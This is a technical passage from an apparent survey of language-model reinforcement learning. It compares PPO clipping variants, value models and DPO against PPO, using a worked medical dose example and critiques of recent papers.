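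They also changed two other common settings. Many PPO implementations divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. Once the policy gets nearly everything right, the true advantages are small, and dividing amplifies the remaining noise to the usual scale of the advantages. Removing this step reduced overfitting on the small dataset but made only a modest difference on a larger one. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 is poorly suited to long answers, because the final reward reaches the first of 1,000 tokens with a weight of about 0.00004. They set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.4L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, which keeps that weight near 0.08 even as answers get longer.

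With these changes, sampling one response per prompt matched or beat a method that compares 16 responses per prompt, on models of up to 30 billion parameters. Both methods used the same total number of responses, but this comparison excludes the compute and memory the value model needs. The recipe also requires a known reward range, which is available with a right-or-wrong checker but usually not with a learned reward model.

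Value models have also done well at larger scale. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, reported a score of 62 on AIME 2024 for a 32-billion-parameter model. VAPO, an earlier method with a value model, scored 60, and DAPO, a GRPO variant with no value model, scored 50. But VAPO did worse than GRPO in the smaller models that Wang and colleagues trained, so the benefit may depend on scale or tuning.

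Other work gives the value model extra reasoning or context. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) have the value model reason in text before it states a value, and report that this improves both the value estimates and the trained policies. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), the value model also receives other attempts at the same problem and their rewards, so it can infer what the policy tends to do next and what earns reward.

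### The clipped objective

Sampling answers is slow, so PPO reuses each batch, and after the first step the samples come from a slightly older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this with each token's probability ratio, $\rho_t = \pi(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

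The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Since $\nabla\rho = \rho\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient coefficient of a token is $\rho\hat A$ where the unclipped term applies and zero where the clipped one does:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | $\rho\hat A$ | $\rho\hat A$ | 0 |
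| Negative advantage | 0 | $\rho\hat A$ | $\rho\hat A$, with no upper limit on $\rho$ |

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the table to one rule: a token keeps its gradient if $\hat A(\rho - 1) \le 0$ or $|\rho - 1| \le \epsilon$. On the first step every ratio should be 1, so clipping should do nothing. In practice, the software that samples answers and the software that trains the model often compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, so some ratios already differ from 1.

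In the dose example, a sampled C stops contributing once C's probability reaches 0.48, and a penalised S stops once S falls to 0.08. Both probabilities can still move past these values. The average step above took C to 0.482, so the sampled Cs contribute nothing to the next step. But M, S and O have ratios of 0.84, 0.91 and 0.87, so samples of them still contribute through their negative advantages. Lowering their probabilities raises C's logit by another 0.10, and C reaches 0.516. The updates stop only when each of the three has lost at least a fifth of its probability, which puts C at 0.52 or more.

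In a real network, shared parameters and the optimiser's momentum can also push a token's probability ratio past the upper clipping boundary. A sample with a positive advantage has zero gradient there, so it does nothing to bring the ratio back.

### Penalised tokens

As the table shows, PPO's clipping sets no limit for a token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, argue that this gap causes most of the harm in GRPO, which uses PPO's clipping but gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A correct step in a failed answer therefore gets a negative advantage, and if its ratio is high, the push to lower its probability is very large. In their runs, only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the highest ratio was about 40.

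They bound the ratio at 0.8 and 1.2 whatever the sign of the advantage. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on three sets of competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem:

| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 61.1 |
| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| GRPO, penalised tokens limited at a ratio of 3 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| GRPO, penalised tokens limited at 1.2 | 37.7 | 67.2 |
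| Both bounds for both signs | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| DAPO | 36.5 | 69.5 |

Closing the gap for penalised tokens brought most of the improvement. DAPO leaves that gap open and instead raises the upper bound for positive advantages to 1.28. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

Liu and Chen's fix is more drastic than its description suggests. In their example, with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, PPO's term in the objective is −5 and theirs is −1.2. But their own derivation shows that a clipped term has zero gradient, so their method removes the term's effect on the update instead of reducing it.

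Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view of these tokens. They never block an update that moves a probability back towards its value at sampling, because such an update brings the two policies closer together. In their experiments, the damage came from penalised tokens whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. These tokens made up at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking only their updates stabilised a method that had no other clipping and collapsed without it. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the method still collapsed.

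Both groups blame negative advantages, as do Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *BAPO*. That paper found that penalised tokens outnumber rewarded ones and dominate the loss, partly because models write longer answers to problems they get wrong. Its method raises both clipping bounds for each batch until rewarded tokens make up a set share of the loss. This beat both fixed symmetric bounds and DAPO's wider upper bound at every degree of staleness tested. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 70.8 on AIME 2024 and 62.5 on AIME 2025, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 87.1 and 80.0.

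### What rare tokens lose

A fixed bound on the ratio limits the change in a token's probability in proportion to its current value, so likely tokens can move much further than unlikely ones. *BandPO* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which can rise by only 0.016 before PPO clips it. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If clipping were a strict limit, that token would need 22 rounds of sampling to reach 0.5, and the policy would have to sample it in every round.

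Clipping the ratio does little to keep the policy stable. Qi and colleagues compare a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first token's ratio is 100, far outside the bounds, although its probability changes by only about 0.01. The second token's probability changes by 0.19, but its ratio is 0.808, which PPO allows.

Several methods therefore let the bound depend on the token's probability. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, allow the ratio to differ from 1 by up to $\sqrt{\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}}$. Qi and colleagues limit how far the whole distribution moves, and their simplest version caps the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. *BandPO* works out the highest and lowest probability a token can have within a given divergence from the old policy. The table shows how far a token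 with a positive advantage can rise under each rule before it loses its gradient:

| Rule | From 0.01 | From 0.4 | From 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.012 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| DAPO, upper bound 1.28 | 0.0128 | 0.51 | no limit |
| Cai and colleagues, $\delta = 0.02$ | 0.024 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Absolute change of at most 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| *BandPO*, KL divergence of at most 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

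The rules differ in overall strictness, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows. DAPO's wider bound lets the rare token's probability rise by an extra 0.0008 and removes the limit on the likely token. Cai and colleagues report relative gains of up to 60% over GRPO on AIME 2024.

Qi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that rare tokens matter. When they turned off PPO's clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster. Ordinary clipping had mostly blocked tokens with probabilities below 0.15, often at points where the model was unsure what to write.

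Removing both the upper and lower bounds for rare tokens worked best. Removing only the upper bound kept the policy varied but did not significantly speed up learning, while removing only the lower bound sped up early learning, but the policy later lost its variety and performance dropped. Xi and colleagues also found that loosening the lower bound alone does harm, but they found that raising the upper bound alone improved results. They changed the bounds for all tokens, not just the rare ones, which might account for the difference.

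### Replacing the clip

A penalty can take the place of clipping altogether. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, adapt one from *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), and maximise

$$\rho\hat A - \frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho - 1)^2.$$

For a sampled C, with an advantage of 0.6, the gradient coefficients compare as follows:

| Probability of C | Ratio | PPO | Quadratic penalty |
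|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.44 | 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0.52 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.39 |

The gradient shrinks to zero at a ratio of 1.2 and then reverses, which pulls back any sample that overshoots. When Çağatan and colleagues reused each batch of maths samples many times, GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. Training with the penalty stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy.

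The penalty also preserved more of the model's general abilities when Llama-3-8B was trained against a learned reward model. They fell by 4–5%, compared with 12–16% under clipping. The score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 59.59 to 55.64 with the penalty and to 47.00 with clipping. Reward grew more slowly early on with the penalty, and some of the ability may have been preserved simply because the policy moved less.

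This result does not fit well with Liu and Chen's diagnosis. For a token with an advantage of −0.4 and a ratio of 5, PPO's coefficient is −2, while the quadratic penalty's is −42. If large pushes against such tokens were enough to cause collapse, the penalty should have made training less stable. The penalty may avoid the problem by keeping ratios from getting that high.

*Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, 2026) clips the product $\rho\hat A$, which scales each token's gradient, rather than $\rho$ alone. A token contributes only while this product is between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a sampled C with an advantage of 0.6 would contribute nothing even on the first step, when $\rho = 1$. The largest positive advantages come from correct answers to prompts that the policy usually fails, so the rule can discard the rare successes that the policy most needs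 to learn from. Accuracy on maths benchmarks was still 1.6 to 4.0 points higher than with PPO and 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than with GRPO, so the discarded updates may have been noisy more often than useful on those tasks.

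## DPO and PPO gradients compared in theory and in training runs

If DPO's answer pairs come from the policy itself, its first update in the dose example points in exactly the same direction as PPO's. Two answers sampled independently are C and M 24% of the time, C and O 16%, and C and S 8%. The rater picks C in all of these pairs. Suppose that any two wrong answers beat each other equally often, so that their labels cancel on average. Every pair starts with a coefficient of 0.05, which gives these average pushes on the logits:

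| Answer | DPO, pairs sampled from the policy | PPO, average over samples |
|---|---|---|
| C (correct) | +0.024 | +0.24 |
| M (mild error) | −0.012 | −0.12 |
| S (dangerous error) | −0.004 | −0.04 |
| O (no answer) | −0.008 | −0.08 |

A larger learning rate would remove the factor-of-ten difference between the two columns. The earlier DPO step on C and S put all of its downward push on S only because someone had chosen to compare those two answers.

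With larger rewards the match is only approximate. The probability that a rater picks the better answer can't exceed 100%, so DPO's average update levels off as the reward gap grows, while PPO's advantage keeps growing in proportion to the gap. The methods also diverge after the first step, because PPO samples new answers from the updated policy, while DPO with a fixed dataset reuses the same pairs.

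### Does DPO push harder on the rejected answer?

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, look for the difference in the loss rather than the data. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi(y_w)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y_l)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi(y_l)}.$$

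For C and S at the start of training, these derivatives are −0.125 and +0.5. The derivative for S, the rejected answer, is four times as large in magnitude because C is four times as likely as S. Ma and colleagues call this gradient imbalance, and they blame it for both DPO's sensitivity to poor data and its tendency to raise the probability of answers outside the dataset.

The imbalance reverses when the rejected answer is more likely than the chosen one. If the chosen answer C has a probability of 0.05 and the rejected answer M has 0.9, the derivative for C is 18 times as large as the one for M. Chen and colleagues found that such pairs are common for Zephyr-7B-DPO.

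A bigger problem is that training can't move probabilities directly. It moves parameters, which change the logits, and the softmax then turns those into probabilities. For C and S, the chain rule gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_C} = 0.125 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.05,$$

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_S} = -\big(0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.4 \times 0.1\big) = -0.05.$$

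The pushes on the two logits are equal and opposite. An unlikely answer's probability responds only weakly to its own logit, which cancels the larger derivative. Ma and colleagues derive the same result in their first theorem. In the earlier DPO step, these pushes raised C's probability by 0.014 and lowered S's by only 0.006, though the fourfold ratio might suggest that S would change more.

The log-probabilities still change by unequal amounts, with C rising by 0.035 and S falling by 0.065. With free logits, these changes are $k(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l))$ and $-k(1 - \pi(y_l) + \pi(y_w))$, where $k$ is the learning rate times the coefficient. But a real model gives any whole answer a probability close to zero, so both changes are close to $k$ in size, even if one answer is a billion times likelier than the other. If DPO does change the log-probabilities of rejected answers more than those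 of chosen answers in practice, the cause must be in the network, for example in the longer parameter gradients that Yuan and colleagues often observed for rejected answers. The analysis by Ma and colleagues can't capture this, because it assumes that the gradients of all logits have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal.

Their comparison with PPO also uses inconsistent measures. They call the reward model's loss balanced because its derivatives with respect to the two rewards are equal and opposite, but so are DPO's with respect to its two implicit rewards. For the policy stage, they argue that PPO focuses on winning answers because the derivative with respect to an answer's probability grows with its reward. With rewards of 1 for C and 0 for S, and leaving out the KL penalty, those derivatives are 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes them 0 and −1, so PPO would appear to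 focus on the losing answer, although its expected update hasn't changed.

A loss balanced in this sense would have equal and opposite derivatives, $-a$ and $+a$, with respect to the two probabilities. In the dose example, it would push the logits of C, M, S and O by $a$ times (+0.28, −0.09, −0.13, −0.06). It would push less against an answer that is already unlikely, much as Gate-DPO does, and could help for the same reason. But it would also do less to suppress a rare but dangerous answer.

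Their simulation suggests that the difference between the DPO and PPO updates comes from the data. It has 100 possible answers in a row, with one bell-shaped curve for how likely the policy is to write each answer and another for how much raters like it. When pairs were drawn uniformly from the row, DPO's largest updates could fall far from both peaks, while a PPO-like update stayed closer to them. When pairs were drawn from the policy, the two updates looked similar, as they do in the dose example.

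### When the two methods share an optimum

DPO's derivation starts from PPO's KL-penalised objective, so under ideal conditions both should end at the same policy. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when the models are too limited to represent the ideal solution. They compare DPO with the two-stage approach of fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it, and at first assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation:

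| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | The two-stage approach finds the best policy available, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy, and the two-stage approach can do worse |
| No | No | Either can win |

In the second row, the policy can't fit every comparison. DPO then favors the policy that best predicts the labels, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Sampling fresh pairs during training doesn't always fix this, even with a sampling scheme designed to make DPO's gradient resemble that of the reward objective. In the last row, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy can implicitly, and DPO with fresh pairs can then outperform both.

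Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to fall short, because its task is harder. The reward model scores a finished answer, so it can use details such as whether the dose is right. The policy must choose its first token according to how all the possible continuations would turn out, and the reference model's token probabilities affect those continuations. This may be why a 6-billion-parameter reward model was enough to train InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy.

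With limited data, the methods can perform differently even if both models are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which the reward for the first token is sparse, depending on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can be fitted using this sparsity, but DPO has to learn a mix of the reward and the reference model, which is not sparse. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error is at most about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, and DPO's is at least about $d/n$.

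Those bounds show an advantage for the reward model only when data are fairly scarce. For example, with $k = 5$, $d = 1{,}000$ and constants ignored, the reward model's error after 10,000 comparisons is at most 0.06 and DPO's is at least 0.1. After a million comparisons, the reward model's error is at most 0.006 and DPO's is at least 0.001, so the bounds no longer show that DPO is worse. The reward model's bound also relies on an estimator designed to find sparse solutions, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't use.

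The experiments tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. The two-stage approach performed better when it could use that model directly but half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO with fresh pairs performed better when the whole policy could be trained but the reward model had to learn from data with most of its layers frozen. In a separate test on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank. The models are small, but the experiments vary one limitation at a time, unlike most comparisons of DPO and PPO.

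#### A reference model that prefers the wrong answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition for the two methods to agree. For every pair, the reference model must satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If this fails, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective still gives the rejected answer, M, a higher probability than C. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 0.05 and M 0.9, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta = 1$. The best policy lowers the odds of M over C from 18:1 to about 6.6:1. Lowering them further would increase the KL penalty by more than the expected reward.

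The failed condition doesn't imply that DPO pursues a different objective from reward-based training, although Yang and colleagues draw that conclusion. With a reward gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters choose C 73% of the time, and DPO trained on those labels also stops at 6.6 to 1 in favour of M. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds whichever answer the best policy makes more likely.

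The proof gets a different result by assuming that every label on a pair favours the same answer. DPO then has no finite optimum, but this is equally true of pairs that meet the condition, and a reward model trained on the same labels would have no finite best reward gap either. The condition is more useful as a warning about the objective that both methods share, which can leave a policy favouring the dispreferred answer if the reference model favours it strongly enough.

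They estimate that Llama-3-8B-Instruct violates the condition on 45.5% of pairs in a standard dataset when $\beta = 0.1$. The reward term shifts the log-ratio by only 0.20 on average, while the reference model's log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69. A shift of 0.20 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, which would mean that raters picked the preferred answer about 50.5% of the time. That seems far too low for labelled pairs. The rewards are probably not on the scale that the Bradley–Terry model requires, in which case the true violation rate is lower.

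A poor reference model seems to hurt DPO in practice. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference worse by fine-tuning Llama on the rejected answers in 20% to 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was between 15.5% and 17.2%. Their own method, which uses a larger target margin in the loss, reached between 24.3% and 27.6% from the same starting models. They did not run PPO from those models, so it is unclear whether PPO would have recovered better.

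### Following the updates through training

Two methods can share an optimum but reach it through very different updates. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether each update moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training.

They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on ordinary conversations and then trained it with either DPO or PPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. The trained model answered prompts from a separate dataset on helpfulness, always choosing its most likely next token. If $y'$ stands for these final answers, the measure at training step $t$ is

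$$G_t = \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log\pi_t(y'),\; -\nabla_\theta L_t \big\rangle,$$

averaged over the final answers. The left-hand vector is the direction that would make those answers more likely, and the right-hand one is the direction of the update. When $G$ is positive, a small step makes the final answers more likely.

Wang and colleagues treat a steadily positive $G$ as the mark of supervised learning, in which the target stays put. Values that are near zero, negative or fluctuating suggest reinforcement learning, in which the model explores and its targets change. They also split each loss into the part that raises answers' probabilities and the part that lowers them:

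| Part of the update | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whole update | Positive throughout | Near zero, slightly negative |
| Raising probabilities | Positive at first, negative after about step 5,500 | Positive |
| Lowering probabilities | Negative at first, positive from about step 3,500 | Negative |

So the push toward preferred answers drives the early part of DPO training, and the push against rejected answers drives the later part, even though the gradient from preferred answers stayed larger throughout.

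Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the model overfits to the preferred answers, after which raising their probability further no longer helps on new prompts. Pushing down rejected answers can still help, because the squeezing effect moves probability to other likely answers. They repeated the measurement with final answers to prompts from the training set, where overfitting shouldn't count against the preferred answers. The swap disappeared, as their explanation predicts.

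#### The size of the coefficient

Wang and colleagues sorted pairs into thirds by the size of DPO's coefficient to test whether the most useful pairs get the largest coefficients. The pairs with the largest coefficients did not consistently contribute the most to $G$. The researchers conclude that the coefficient is a poor reward signal and mainly limits overfitting, by reducing the weight of pairs the model has already learned.

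The formula gives a small coefficient when the margin is large. One sentence in the paper says instead that pairs with a small margin get a small coefficient, though the paper states the relationship correctly elsewhere. We also can't learn much from the early measurements about how useful the coefficient is as a signal, because every pair starts with the same coefficient and the thirds differ little until the margins spread out.

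For PPO, Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into thirds by the absolute size of their advantages. The third with the largest values worked most strongly against the final answers, and its average advantage was negative. These were mostly tokens that training was making less likely. The middle third also worked against the final answers, although its average advantage was positive. The researchers interpret this as a sign of exploration, in which PPO reinforces a choice that looks good at the time and later replaces it with a better one. The third with the smallest values had little effect either way.

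#### What the endpoint test can and can't detect

Judging each step by where training ended biases $G$ towards positive values. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the learning rate times the sum of all the $G_t$ is the total rise in the final answers' log-probability. A model's own final answers will usually be more likely at the end of training than at the beginning, so $G$ should be positive on balance for almost any method. DPO's positive values are therefore less informative than they look. They also don't measure answer quality, since DPO would move just as steadily towards worse answers if every label were reversed.

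PPO's slightly negative values are stranger, since they imply that training made the final answers less likely. This could happen if the policy became more varied, or the approximation may be failing. $G$ ignores the effects of AdamW, the optimiser used for both methods, which rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum over from earlier steps. Wang and colleagues measured $G$ only every 1,000 steps for DPO and every 400 for PPO, and they acknowledge that this may miss finer changes.

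PPO's formula does not force $G$ towards zero. If the trained model in the dose example ends up answering C, then sampling C, which has an advantage of +0.6, gives $G = 0.30$. Sampling M gives 0.16, O gives 0.12 and S gives 0.08. Every possible sample moves the policy towards C, so the test would classify PPO here as supervised learning.

The result for Pythia may arise partly because the sampled answers are similar. The same model generates the rewarded, penalised and final answers, so raising the probability of any sample tends to make the final answers more likely, and lowering it tends to make them less likely. These effects could nearly cancel even without much exploration. This can't explain the swap in DPO, so the swap is the more interesting of the two results.

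Wang and colleagues also left batches with unusually large gradients out of the measurement, to imitate the gradient clipping that developers normally use. However, clipping shrinks such an update without changing its direction, whereas leaving out the batch removes the update entirely. When they included these batches, DPO's curve changed noticeably, and they report that such batches typically gave large negative values. The steady progress they found for DPO therefore applies only to batches without unusually large gradients.

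#### Removing the parts that seem to work against the result

Wang and colleagues tested whether parts of the loss with a negative $G$ are harmful by removing them and comparing the models' answers. For DPO, they dropped either the push against rejected answers during the first 3,000 steps or the push toward preferred answers after step 6,000. For PPO, they dropped either the third of tokens with the largest advantages or the middle third. Each change worsened the results, made training less stable, or both. Removing the top third of tokens lowered performance, while removing the middle third mainly caused instability.

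Smaller adjustments helped. Controlled DPO starts with all the weight on preferred answers and gradually moves it to rejected ones. Controlled PPO reduces the weight of tokens with large or medium advantages. Hybrid PPO periodically weakens the push against penalised tokens, by at most 8% in the main runs. Halving that push made the model overfit to answers that happened to score well early on.

The measurements for Qwen3-1.7B were broadly similar to those for Pythia, with DPO moving steadily towards the final answers and PPO staying exploratory. For Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues report only the quality of the trained models. When they ran DPO on Pythia without supervised fine-tuning first, the push towards preferred answers dominated, and the push against rejected ones had little influence on the final answers. This fits their overfitting explanation, since fine-tuning beforehand may make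 the model overfit sooner.

### Which method produces better models?

The same experiments provide a recent head-to-head result. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The table gives average win rates over five runs, using the best settings found for each method:

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 72.1% | 67.7% |
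| Controlled DPO | 79.9% | 87.9% | 69.5% |
| PPO | 56.0% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Controlled PPO | 57.8% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| Hybrid PPO | 56.9% | 61.2% | 57.0% |

DPO beat PPO by 12 to 21 points, while scores varied by less than half a point between runs. But PPO scored only slightly above the 50% that an unchanged model would get, so these PPO runs may have barely improved the model. They sampled one answer per prompt and cut it off at 256 tokens for Pythia and 400 for the other two models, while the test allowed 512. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and PPO never trained on answers beyond those limits. DPO also learned from the existing answers in UltraFeedback, many of which come from stronger models, whereas PPO could only reinforce answers the policy generated itself.

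Qwen's jump from 72.1% to 87.9% under controlled DPO also needs cautious interpretation. Ordinary DPO used a learning rate for Qwen that was 100 times the one for Pythia, though with a larger batch, so the baseline may have been weak. The other two models gained only 3.2 and 1.8 points.

Most earlier comparisons favoured PPO over DPO. Shi and colleagues summarise two of them, both from 2024. In their summary, Xu and colleagues found that DPO could favour answers unlike any in its training data, and that PPO consistently won if developers normalised the advantages, used large batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy, while Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had reported that DPO beat PPO, but their reward model started from GPT-2 Large and was fairly weak.

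Shi and colleagues see a pattern in which PPO does better than DPO with a strong reward model and worse with a weak one. This pattern matches their theory and small experiments, though the older studies differ in many other ways. It doesn't easily explain the newer result for Pythia and Qwen, where Wang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, several times larger than the policies it scored, and PPO still trailed by a wide margin. Short samples and tuning seem more likely causes. DPO looks like the safer choice for a developer with a fixed set of comparisons and little time for tuning. PPO has more to offer when the reward is reliable and there is enough compute to sample widely.

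### Putting PPO's clipping into a pairwise loss

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, tried to combine DPO's use of existing pairs with PPO's protection against large changes. Their method takes a snapshot of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, before making several updates on the same batch. It then multiplies each implicit reward $h$ by the answer's probability ratio $\rho$, measured against the snapshot:

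$$\tilde m = \rho_w h_w - \rho_l h_l, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}, \qquad h = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

A second version of this margin clips the ratios to between 0.85 and 1.15. The loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the smaller margin, plus a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model.

An answer outside the clipping range still contributes a gradient under Liu and colleagues' own formula, although they state that it contributes none, as in PPO. PPO multiplies the ratio by an advantage that stays fixed during the update, so the gradient is zero once clipping makes the ratio constant. In Liu and colleagues' method, the clipped ratio multiplies an implicit reward that still depends on the policy. The gradient therefore still raises the probability of a preferred answer whose ratio is above 1.15, with 1.15 in place of the true ratio.

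There is a further problem inside the clipping range. The derivative of $\rho h$ with respect to an answer's log-probability is

$$\rho\,\beta\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

which turns negative when the answer falls below about 37% of its probability under the reference model. From then on, the loss pushes a preferred answer *down* and a rejected answer up. Liu and colleagues note the factor in brackets but expect it to stay close to 1. In ordinary DPO, whole answers can fall much further than this, as the average preferred answer did in Mouiche and Bahi's runs on Pythia. The new method would then make likelihood displacement worse, unless its KL penalty kept the policy close enough to the reference to prevent it.

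They trained three small models on 400 pairs from each of three datasets and tested whether the preferred answer had the higher implicit reward in 100 other pairs. Each cell gives DPO's accuracy first and the new method's second:

| Model | HH-RLHF dialogue | UltraFeedback | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.58, 0.62 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.80, 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.57, 0.65 | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.77, 0.63 |
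| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.62, 0.66 | 0.42, 0.46 | 0.80, 0.73 |

The new method did better than DPO in six of the nine cases but clearly worse on Orca with the two larger models. With 100 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of the gains could be chance. Another table in the paper lists 0.547 instead of 0.62 for the method with GPT-2 on dialogue. A second variant, which measures implicit rewards against a baseline that changes with the policy, matched or beat DPO in all nine cases.

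The evidence on stability is somewhat better. For GPT-2 on dialogue, the method's average divergence from the reference model per token was 0.87, compared with 1.13 for DPO. Without clipping, the divergence rose to about 61 and accuracy fell to roughly chance. But training with clipping also collapsed when each batch was used for five updates instead of three, as one would expect if clipping weakens the updates without stopping them. Liu and colleagues did not compare the method with PPO or evaluate any answers that the trained models wrote, so it is too early to say whether it combines the strengths of DPO and PPO.

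## Can binary labels and rewards separate mild from severe errors?

Given only yes-or-no feedback, none of the three methods pushes harder against a wrong answer because it is dangerous. The table compares the updates for the slightly wrong dose, M, and the dangerously wrong one, S:

| Update | M | S |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on C, push on the logit | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| DPO with C preferred, push on the rejected answer's logit | −0.05 | −0.05 |
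| PPO, advantage when the policy samples the answer | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| PPO, average push on the logit | −0.12 | −0.04 |

Any differences in the numbers arise because M is three times as likely as S. Swapping the consequences of the two errors would not change any number in the table.

With PPO, penalizing the mild error (M) can make the severe one (S) more likely. When the policy samples M and gets a reward of 0, the logits of C, M, S and O change by (+0.16, −0.28, +0.04, +0.08). One step with a learning rate of 1 lowers M's probability from 0.300 to 0.223 and raises S's from 0.100 to 0.102. Averaged over all samples, S's probability still falls, but only because the updates from other samples outweigh this one.

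Real models with the same error rate can make errors of very different severity. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open models 10,000 factual questions and scored the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. But in the curves fitted to their more serious errors, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral. A right-or-wrong reward would give both models the same average score.

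It is less clear how common such differences are. Wang reports that, of 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different severity curves when humans did the scoring, and 31 did when AI judges did the scoring. The lower figure seems safer, because the human raters scored only about 35 answers from each of 15 models, and 15 models make only 105 pairs, not 210.

### Intensity from repeated comparisons

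Binary labels can still carry intensity if enough raters compare the same answers. Suppose 95% of raters prefer C to S, but only 70% prefer C to M, because some see little wrong with a small error in the dose. At the start of DPO training, the average coefficient is $\beta$ times the amount by which the share of raters who prefer C exceeds one half:

| Pair | Prefer C | Average first DPO coefficient, $\beta = 0.1$ | Fitted reward gap |
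|---|---|---|---|
| C and S | 95% | 0.045 | 2.94 |
| C and M | 70% | 0.020 | 0.85 |

The dangerous dose gets more than twice the push that the mild error gets, although each label is a single bit. The difference persists to the end of training. At the start, C is 4 times as likely as S and 1.3 times as likely as M. With $\beta = 1$, DPO on these labels would stop when those ratios reached 76 and 3.1.

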